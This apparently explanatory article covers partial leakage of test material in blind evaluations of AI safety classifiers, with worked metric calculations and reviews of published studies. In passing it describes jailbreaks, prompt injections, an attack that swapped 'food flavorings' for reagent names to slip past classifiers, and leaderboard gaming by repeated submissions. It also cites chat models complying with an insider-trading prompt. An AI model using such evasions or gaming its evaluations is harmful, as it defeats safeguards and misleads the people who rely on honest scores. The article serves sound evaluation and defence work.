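# Declaring and reporting partial leakage of test material in blind evaluations of AI safety classifiers

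## What is a blind evaluation of a safety classifier, and what is partial leakage?

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, usually so that a larger AI system can block the text or send it to a reviewer. Buyers and researchers compare classifiers by their test scores. A score is easiest to trust when the evaluation is blind, meaning that the developer (the organisation that built the classifier) had no contact with the test material before finishing its work. Many evaluations are only partly blind because the developer has seen some of the test items, knows the rules the labellers followed, or has received scores for earlier versions of the classifier. This is called partial leakage. A declaration of leakage is a published statement of what the developer knew about the test set, when it knew it, and what it did with that knowledge.

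### Errors, scores and thresholds

A safety classifier can screen the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or screen the model's response. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls these an input guard and an output guard in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. An input guard that blocks a prompt saves the cost of running the main model, while an output guard catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that uses both. Its output classifier estimates, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the full response is to be harmful, and the system cuts the response off once the estimate passes a threshold. In a later design, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one classifier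 reads the response together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to make the main model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. The classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold of 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
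| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (80 out of 125, or 64%). F1, which most comparisons report first, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

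Now the developer moves the threshold and changes nothing else.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more innocent users. The F1 score is the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, although the classifier flags five times as many harmless prompts at 0.5 and misses twice as many harmful ones at 0.8. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) therefore reported the two error rates separately for the 11 systems they tested. GPT-4, simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, a specialised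 system from NVIDIA, caught between 80% and 86% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same classifier at the same threshold of 0.5 would score 0.86 instead of 0.71. This proportion varies at least as much between real benchmarks. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest, a hand-written set that tests for excessive blocking, are unsafe.

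No threshold is right for every product. Artificial Analysis recommends favouring recall in clinical tools and few false alarms in consumer chat. Some systems use more than one cut-off. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose confident flags can trigger an automatic block, while less confident ones go to a stronger classifier or a human. Anthropic's newer system has a first stage that uses little compute. A high false-positive rate is acceptable there because that stage refuses nothing itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage.

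The right threshold also differs between benchmarks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a classifier that labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial cases as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so the two modes behave like two thresholds. On ToxicChat, the largest version scored an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public benchmark, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The two groups of labellers probably drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Knowing where a benchmark's labellers drew that line can therefore raise a classifier's F1 by 14 or 15 points, even if no test items have leaked.

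### Who is blind, and to what

In a blind evaluation, the developer has not seen the test items or their labels when it freezes the classifier, meaning that it stops changing the weights, the threshold and any instructions the classifier runs with. Human labellers can also be blinded, to keep their expectations out of the labels. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, the researchers checked by hand 67 responses that a filter had flagged as refusals, without knowing which model had written each one, and confirmed that 63 were refusals. Blinding the labellers doesn't affect what the developer knows, so a test can have either kind of blinding without the other.

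Google DeepMind (2026) uses "double-blind" in a third sense, for an arrangement in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

A blind evaluation involves three roles. The developer builds the classifier, the evaluator runs the test and reports the result, and the benchmark owner holds the test items and decides who may see them. One organisation often fills two or all three of these roles. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind pilot in which a different organisation filled each role. Google owned the model (a chat model, not a classifier), the research institute AVERI evaluated it, and the industry consortium MLCommons owned the benchmark.

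A proprietary benchmark is a test set that outsiders cannot inspect, and it may belong to the developer or to a third party. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a result on a developer-owned set. The two classifiers read a written policy at run time and label text under it. On OpenAI's internal set, the larger one reached 46.3% "multi-policy accuracy", a demanding measure that counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels under every policy supplied. The paper also reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public sets, which outsiders can obtain and run the models on. For the 46.3%, they have only OpenAI's account. OpenAI as a company had access to its own test, but a reader would need to know whether the people who trained the classifier did.

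MLCommons, a third party, keeps the official test prompts for its AILuminate benchmark private. AILuminate grades chatbots, but a classifier benchmark could be run the same way. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, version 1.0 has 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading and 12,000 practice prompts for developers, both drawn at random from one pool. A tenth of the practice set is public, and the rest is available on request. The hazard definitions are also public. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, had explained that hiding test items stops developers from optimising for a known list, and that clear definitions still give them something to aim at. They also conceded that hidden tests may reduce trust somewhat.

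### What can leak

Several research groups have categorised the ways test material reaches a model. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish exposure to the annotation guidelines, to the raw text and to the labels. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) defines four levels of severity, with full exposure of items and labels at the top. Neither scheme was made for safety classifiers or covers feedback from scores. The list below combines them with later work and runs from the most specific knowledge to the least, though the order of the middle entries is a matter of judgement.

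1. Items with their labels. A developer can train on them directly, or an automated web crawl can sweep them into the training data without anyone noticing. Either way the classifier may reproduce remembered answers. If the labels belong to the test portion of a benchmark, Sainz and colleagues regard the experiment as completely invalid. Example: 300 benchmark prompts, each marked harmful or harmless, sit in the fine-tuning data.

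2. Items alone. Staff can label the prompts themselves and train on the result, or read them and, half-consciously, write similar training examples. Where a model produced the official labels, anyone who obtains that model can regenerate them. Ghosh and colleagues keep the details of their automatic grader secret for a related reason: a developer could install the grader as a guardrail and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. Example: the developer's server logs hold every prompt that an evaluator sent.

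3. Near-duplicates and translations. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, class these with direct exposure, on the test of whether holding the item back would have prevented it. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise cites work that treats synonym swaps and translation as contamination. Safety classifiers are especially open to this, because their developers multiply training data on purpose. Sharma and colleagues paraphrased and translated their synthetic prompts, and the Qwen Team translated training samples into 15 additional languages. One leaked prompt can go into such a process and come out in many forms that a search for matching text would miss. Example: an English test question about forging prescriptions turns up in the training data in Korean.

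4. The templates or generator. The authors of the MLCommons v0.5 benchmark built all 43,090 of its items from templates, combining sentence fragments. A developer with the fragments could rebuild much of such a set, or train on its close relatives. Without any intent, a classifier trained on the same patterns may learn the frame of the sentence and not the harm in it. Example: most harmful items share one opening phrase, and the classifier learns to flag the phrase.

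5. The source datasets. Benchmark authors often draw on public collections, as Mariaccia and colleagues did for their base prompts, and a developer may have trained on the same collections years earlier. If the authors copied prompts unchanged, this is really exposure to items. If they wrote new prompts from the source material, Angulo and colleagues call the exposure derivative, and keeping the benchmark private does not prevent it. Commercial suppliers are another common source: the AILuminate appendix lists the risk that a vendor sells the same prompts to several customers, which MLCommons forbids by contract. Example: the training set and the test set both take jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from one online forum.

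6. The labelling policy and harm categories. A developer can relabel its own training data to match, and a detailed policy settles many borderline cases at once. AILuminate's published standard, for instance, accepts medical or financial advice if it carries a disclaimer. With a classifier that reads its policy at run time, supplying the policy is part of the task and not a leak, though a rival trained under another policy then competes at a disadvantage. Example: the developer learns that disclaimers excuse advice and changes 2,000 training labels.

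7. Scores by category. These tell a developer where its classifier fails. It may respond with a real improvement, or with changes that fit only this test set, and from inside the company the two can look alike. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied developers who adapt to feedback on several criteria at once. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of test items needed for a reliable estimate of the best score grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Their attacks on benchmarks with five to ten criteria produced large gaps between scores on the reused items and scores on fresh ones. How often ordinary development runs into this problem they leave open. Example: a report shows weak recall on self-harm, and the developer tunes the next version until that figure rises.

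8. One overall score. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, points out that each score carries some information about the hidden labels, which later submissions can use. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) demonstrates the extreme case. The attacker makes many independent submissions, keeps those that score barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and combines them by majority vote. On 1,000 test items, fewer than 1,000 submissions lifted the leaderboard score from 0.5 to 0.8. Example: the developer submits the same classifier at 20 thresholds and keeps the best.

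The order ranks disclosures by how much each one reveals about individual items, not by the total damage. A thousand overall scores can help a developer more than ten leaked prompts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, as a real case of accumulation. Its organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

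The 2024 survey counts even knowledge of the label distribution as exposure. The worked example above shows why, since a developer who knows that a tenth of the items are harmful can pick a threshold that suits that mix.

### Why leakage is usually partial

Information about a benchmark can get out in several ways, each of which exposes only part of it. Owners release some of it deliberately, as MLCommons does with its hazard definitions and 1,200 practice prompts. Trask and colleagues note that an evaluator who tests a proprietary model through the developer's interface exposes the prompts in plain text. The labels stay with the evaluator. A web crawl collects only what is online at the time.

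Partial leakage can mean that the developer knows everything about some test items, or something about all of them. The 2025 survey's distinction between full and partial contamination of a dataset covers only the first meaning. If 300 prompts leaked from a set of 3,000, an evaluator can compare scores on the exposed and unexposed items. That comparison isn't possible if the labelling policy leaked, because the policy applies to every item and leaves no unexposed subset.

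It also matters what happened to the material once it arrived: staff may have seen some of the items, some of the items may have been in the training data, or the company may have used the test results to choose a threshold or a version. Any of these can be true without the others. An engineer may read fifty test prompts in a meeting and never use them in training. A public sample may enter the training data through a crawl that nobody at the company examined. The share of test items that appear in the training data, exactly or nearly, is the train-test overlap, and it can be high even when every employee honestly reports having seen none of the items.

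Developers can use test results to choose which version of a model to publish. Trask and colleagues note that one leading laboratory tried 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. Such selection is done openly, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls it common practice. It cites RoBERTa, a well-known language model, whose developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported their result on that same data.

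Qwen3Guard's published scores show how much such a choice can raise a classifier's scores without any change in its training. The largest version averages an F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks, but the Qwen Team calculated that average using whichever of the two modes did better on each benchmark, according to a note under the table. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86. PolyGuard, a competing classifier with only one mode, averages 87.0 in the same table, so Qwen3Guard ranks higher only when its mode is chosen separately for each benchmark. The method is defensible in that benchmarks follow different policies and a customer would also pick the mode that fits its own, although the customer has to pick before seeing the labels.

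## How much does earlier exposure to test material change a safety classifier's score?

Safety classifiers usually score higher on familiar material than on new material, with differences of about 1 to 57 percentage points in published comparisons. Most of these figures also reflect other differences between the two sets of items. Researchers have deliberately added test items to training data, but for language models that answer mathematics, reasoning and programming questions, not for safety classifiers. Those experiments produced gains of 10 to 20 points under some conditions, no gain under others, and sometimes a loss.

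### Exposure and distribution shift

A classifier can do worse on new test items than on old ones for two unrelated reasons. The old items may have been in its training data (exposure), or the new items may differ in kind from those it was built on (distribution shift). For example, a classifier trained on blunt requests for bomb recipes may miss a polite question from a supposed safety auditor, even if none of the blunt test items had leaked. If exposure explains the drop, the old score was too high, whereas if distribution shift explains it, the old score may have been accurate for its own kind of prompt but a poor guide to other kinds.

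*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, separates the effect of exposure from that of distribution shift. It trains each model once and scores it on the official test set, on the same set without the images that also occur in the training data, and on an outside collection. The difference between the first two scores measures the effect of exposure. Any further drop on the outside collection points to distribution shift. The paper warns that people routinely misread a small exposure effect as proof that a benchmark is sound.

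This design requires a list of the exposed items, which outsiders rarely have. Developers can make one by searching their own training data. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports finding 899 of one benchmark's 900 prompts in the training data and discarding that benchmark. It also reports finding 149 of another benchmark's 1,000 prompts and scoring the classifier on the other 851. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlap of up to 27% on a single benchmark.

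### Public prompts against new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57 points. Eight others scored between 6.5 and 45.6 points lower on the new prompts. Young suggests that the classifiers had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because their training data contained them, but concedes that the gap cannot prove this. Nobody checked which public prompts were in any classifier's training data.

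The two groups also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). The mix strongly affects the accuracy of a classifier that flags very little, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, which passed 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. If it performed at these rates on both groups, its accuracy would be 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. The mix would therefore produce a 24-point gap even without earlier exposure, compared with the 26.2-point gap Young reports.

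Recall on harmful prompts is a fairer comparison because the mix doesn't affect it. Young doesn't give recall separately for the two groups, but the published percentages are enough to work it out within a narrow range. For LlamaGuard-3-8B:

- It flagged 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 204.
- It was right on 24.8% of the 145 new prompts, which is 36. Between 0 and 10 of those 36 were harmless prompts, so it flagged between 26 and 36 of the 135 new harmful ones, or 19% to 27%.
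- The remaining 168 to 178 flagged prompts belong to the 800 public harmful ones, which gives 21% to 22%.

This classifier therefore has little or no gap. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 767 harmful prompts in total and classified 49 new prompts correctly. By the same calculation, it flagged 39 to 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts (29% to 36%) and 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones (90% to 91%), a gap of 54 to 62 percentage points.

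The table repeats the calculation for every classifier whose published figures allow it. (WildGuard-7B's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts, and Young gives no separate scores for LlamaGuard-7B.)

| Classifier | Reported accuracy gap (points) | Recall, public harmful prompts | Recall, new harmful prompts | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
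| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 90% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 96% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |

A small gap between scores on old and new prompts does not always mean that a classifier works well. Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the classifier that generalises best, but it got only half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the harmless ones right. Young also reports that it let through just 12.5% of harmful prompts, so for more than a third of the harmful prompts it apparently returned nothing that the scoring script could read as a verdict. A classifier with that problem will fail on both old and new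 prompts, which keeps the gap small.

Four classifiers in the table still show a clear gap in recall, and the main alternative explanation to earlier exposure is the style of the prompts. Many of the new prompts give a professional pretext for a harmful request, such as a penetration test or a thesis on ransomware. Across all ten classifiers, the error rate was 96.8% on prompts with a business pretext and 76.6% on those with a research pretext. Error rates also varied widely among the public prompts, from 8.9% on the easiest JailbreakBench category to 56.9% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Something other than publication must account for most of that 48-point spread.

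Some of the labels are debatable too. The new set includes a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Young's error table lists prompts in these categories as misses when a classifier lets them through. The study's annotators agreed closely with one another, but the classifiers' developers had never seen the annotators' policy and may have deliberately defined unsafe prompts differently.

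A better test would rewrite the public prompts in the new style and write new prompts in the old one. Even then, a lower score on the rewritten prompts would not prove earlier exposure, because guard models are sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses without changing their meaning and gave them to six guard models. In one example, a model rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as safe, with a score of 0.98, and a differently worded refusal as unsafe, with 0.41. With the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 83% of the responses on which the original verdict was uncertain, but for only 0.25% of those the model had confidently rated safe. An evaluator who uses paraphrases to look for memorised items therefore needs to know how much paraphrasing changes the classifier's verdicts on material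 it has never seen.

### Leaving out a whole data source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) came closer to a controlled experiment by training classifiers for the study, and so knew what data they had seen. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that use a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a prompt is malicious. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email) and ordinary text.

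Fomin tested the probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation divides the pooled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the training and test items come from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on all the datasets but one and tests on that one.

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, a drop of 8.4 points. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Probes built on three other language models lost 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

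Both methods keep the test items out of the training data, although near-duplicates within a dataset could still land on both sides of an ordinary split. So a gap of this size can arise without any leak of test items, from familiarity with their source alone. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so in these a probe can predict the label by recognising the source. For example, if every email in the training data is harmless, a probe can label harmless test emails correctly from their formatting alone. On five datasets with a real mixture of labels, the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points.

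The effect varied widely between sources. On one mixed dataset, jayavibhav, the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not. On another, safeguard, accuracy was 97.9% with that training and 96.7% without it. If a developer declares that it used "the same source" as the benchmark, the effect on accuracy could therefore be about 25 points or about 1 point.

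Leaving out a dataset can also remove useful knowledge. Fomin's password-extraction attacks, in which a user tries to make a model reveal a secret, were all in one merged dataset. When the probe was trained without it, accuracy on those attacks fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, partly because the probe lost shortcuts peculiar to the dataset and partly because it had not been trained on this kind of attack. The 8.4 points include both effects.

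Fomin's results also show that one classifier can fail on a dataset where another succeeds, even when neither has trained on it. This weakens one argument for leakage in Qwen3Guard's case, which is that the new prompts cannot simply be harder because some other classifiers did about as well on them as on the public ones. On a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, which none of the probes had trained on, the probe built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

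A commercial developer's figures show a smaller drop. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents a prompt-injection detector, gives an accuracy of 99.93% on the evaluation data used during training and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Recall hardly changed, while precision fell from 99.9% to 91.6%. If the two sets had a similar mix of prompts, the additional errors on the second set were mainly false alarms.

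### A perfect score and a zero

The same detector, from Protect AI, has one of the most extreme pairs of scores in this literature, with an F1 of 1.000 on one test set and 0.000 on another. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report both scores in *GuardNet*, which compares their own small classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks with its rivals. The detector scored 1.000 on a proprietary benchmark of 50 prompts written by a language model. They declare partial leakage for this benchmark because the language model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. The detector scored 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, which they treat as blind. They interpret the two scores as evidence of memorisation and of a complete failure on attacks published after the detector's release.

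A simpler explanation is that the second set tests a different task. Its harmful items are plain requests, for example for a defamatory article about a president's drug use, with no hidden instruction or trick to get round a safeguard. Protect AI built the detector for prompt injections and warns on the model card that it does not detect jailbreaks. When Fomin ran it on plain harmful requests from two other collections, it caught 0% of them, though it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts. One of those collections, AdvBench, dates from 2023, the year before the detector came out, so the detector's failures can't be fully explained by the attacks being new. The detector could also have got its perfect score on the other set without memorisation, since those 50 prompts included the attacks it was built to find.

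The paper also wrongly presents the zero as the detector's best F1 over all possible thresholds. On a set that is half harmful, a classifier that flags every prompt has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667, so no classifier's best F1 can be lower than that. The zero must come from a single fixed threshold. GuardNet's own best F1 on JBB-Behaviors, 0.714, is only slightly above the score for flagging everything.

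GuardNet's F1 on the 50 prompts was 0.92, about 0.21 higher than the 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. Much of this difference may come from the choice of threshold. GuardNet scored about 0.77 on the 50 prompts at the default threshold of 0.5, and reached 0.92 only at 0.65. Neves and colleagues write in one place that they calibrated that threshold on validation data, but in a figure caption they write that their scores are the best they found by trying thresholds on the benchmark itself. If the caption is right, up to 0.15 of the F1 came from access to the test results, regardless of what the language model had copied. They also chose the threshold for the 0.714 on the JBB-Behaviors test set, so a blind score there would probably have been lower.

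### Test items added to the training data on purpose

Isolating the effect of exposure requires two versions of one model that differ only in whether their training data contained the test items. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The researchers trained small language models from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set to the training text. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as those trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it.

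Some of these findings should carry over to safety classifiers. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect of the leaked copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same for multiple-choice tests, which are closer to classification. A few leaked prompts in a very large training set may therefore have little effect on a classifier's score. The threshold of about 100 copies probably doesn't carry over. The researchers found that longer solutions were harder to reproduce from memory, and a classifier only has to return a label, so fewer copies may be enough to affect its score.

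Their largest model had 344 million parameters, and the clean models could solve almost none of the problems, which left a lot of room for improvement. A working classifier has less room because it is already right about most items. If its recall is 80% and a tenth of the harmful test items leak, memorizing those items perfectly would add only about two points to its recall, assuming the leak doesn't affect the other items.

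Many safety classifiers are existing language models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Even a few copies of test material in that dataset can affect the classifier's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares fine-tuned versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for the version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

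In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that bears most directly on partial leakage. They split each of three benchmarks in half: MuSR (reasoning about stories), MBPP (programming) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They fine-tuned the language model Olmo 3 on either exact copies or altered versions of the problems in one half, then tested it on the original problems from both halves.

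| Benchmark and training material | Accuracy before | Exposed half | Unexposed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, regenerated versions | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, altered versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 36.9% | 28.0% | 28.4% |

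On MuSR, exposure to half the benchmark raised accuracy by about 21 points on both halves. An evaluator who compared exposed with unexposed items would have found a difference of 0.6 points and might have concluded that the leak was harmless. With exact copies of MBPP, the same comparison would have revealed most of the inflation, because the gain stayed largely in the exposed half.

The researchers also tested a lower level of exposure on MuSR, based on how often they found altered versions of MBPP problems in Olmo's training data. Including four altered versions of each exposed item in 10,000 training examples raised accuracy on the unexposed half by 10 to 11 points over clean fine-tuning in three models. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

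These gains on unexposed items seem to conflict with the finding that Schaeffer's models failed on reworded problems. The results probably differ because Olmo 3 was already a capable model and, in the half-and-half experiments, trained on worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. It could therefore learn how to approach that kind of problem as well as the answers. Its accuracy on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests that the skill was narrow, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that benchmark throughout.

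None of these experiments used a safety classifier, but it is reasonable to infer that leaked safety prompts would sometimes affect scores on unleaked items in the same way. A classifier can learn the benchmark's labelling policy from a few hundred leaked items with their labels, and the same policy applies to all the other items. If the items also come from templates, the classifier can learn from the leaked ones what the rest look like.

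### When exposure lowers the score

Exposure can also lower a score. In the last row of the table above, Olmo 3 lost more than eight points on both halves after training on heavily altered versions of the logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the alterations may have made the training material too different from the real test.

In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, an Aithos Foundation study, Henselmans and Libert (2026) suspected a similar effect in safety tests of chat models. They generated 200 variants of a well-known published prompt in which a model acting as a stock trader is pressured to use inside information. The variants had the same meaning but different lengths, and they ran each one 100 times on every model. Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt and in 1% of runs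 on the much shorter variants. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs on much shorter variants and in about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

One possible explanation is that the published prompt had entered the training data along with accounts of models misbehaving in response to it, and that later models learned to imitate that behavior. The evidence for this is weak, and Henselmans and Libert leave the cause open. They did not establish that either model had trained on the prompt, and the original dataset contained a special string so that developers could filter it out. Variants of about the same length as the original also produced high violation rates, so length, or the extra pressure that a longer prompt can describe, may account for much of the result. Llama 2, an older model, behaved worse as prompts got longer but showed no special reaction to the published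 one.

Exposure can also lower a safety classifier's score more directly. Labelling policies differ between benchmarks, so the developer may have trained on test prompts with labels that conflict with the benchmark's. For example, a developer might collect a leaked prompt from a forum and label it unsafe under a strict policy, while the benchmark's owner counts it as safe. The better the classifier remembers that prompt, the more likely it is to get it wrong.

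## What can be concluded from a score when part of the test set was seen?

An evaluator who knows which items the developer saw can score the classifier on the others alone. That score is a fair estimate of performance on unseen material from the same benchmark, unless exposure to the leaked items also helped with the rest. If the evaluator publishes only a total, readers can still work out a range for the score on the unexposed items, though possibly a wide one. Leakage through scores requires a different calculation, because it leaves no unexposed items to score separately.

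### Splitting the score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful items and the developer has seen 200 of them. The classifier flags 920 items, including 198 of those 200.

| | Items | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 200 | 198 | 99.0% |
| Unexposed | 800 | 722 | 90.25% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92.0% |

Overall recall is the average of the two groups' recalls, weighted by their share of the items:

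0.92 = (0.2 × 0.99) + (0.8 × 0.9025)

The figure of 90.25% rests on 800 items, so it has a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for proportions that stays reliable close to 0% and 100%. For a proportion p measured on n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9025 and n = 800 for the unexposed items, the formula gives an interval of 88.0% to 92.1%. Applying it to all 1,000 items gives a narrower interval, 90.2% to 93.5%, but treats the 200 exposed items as if the developer had never seen them.

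The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which items built from the same template are not. If the 800 items were ten variants each of 80 templates, and the classifier got either all ten variants of a template right or all ten wrong, the effective sample size would be 80 and the interval would run from about 82% to 95%.

The false positive rate can be split between seen and unseen items in the same way, using the harmless items. F1 can't, because precision depends on both harmful and harmless items. If an evaluator reports only F1 for the full set, readers therefore can't separate the results for seen and unseen items. The raw counts would let them calculate any of these measures.

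### When only the total is published

Now suppose the developer declares that 200 items leaked but publishes only the total number flagged, 920. At most 200 of the flagged items were exposed, so at least 720 were unexposed. Recall on the 800 unexposed items is therefore between 90% (720/800) and 100%.

A buyer may also want to know what the classifier would have scored on all 1,000 items if the developer had seen none of them. In the worst case, it flagged all 200 exposed items only because the developer had seen them, and its recall would otherwise have been 720/1,000, or 72%. Both calculations depend heavily on the size of the leak.

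| Exposed items | Possible recall on unexposed items | Lowest possible recall on the full set without exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.8% to 93.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 91.6% to 96.8% | 87% |
| 200 | 90% to 100% | 72% |
| 500 | 84% to 100% | 42% |

Even in the worst case, a leak of 2% of the items can change the total score only slightly, as long as it didn't affect the results on the other 98%.

Publishing the 198 determines recall on the unexposed items but hardly narrows the answer to the buyer's question. The classifier flagged 722 unexposed items, and without exposure it might have flagged anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so recall on the full set could have been anywhere from 72.2% to 92.2%.

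To narrow that range, readers need to know how the items were exposed. If the exposed items were a random draw from the full set, the other 800 are too, and the 90.25% recall on those 800 is a good estimate for the whole set. If the exposed items were unusually hard, such as new jailbreaks, and an unexposed classifier would have caught 60% of them, recall on the full set would have been 84.2%. If they were easy and it would have caught 98%, recall on the full set would have been 91.8%.

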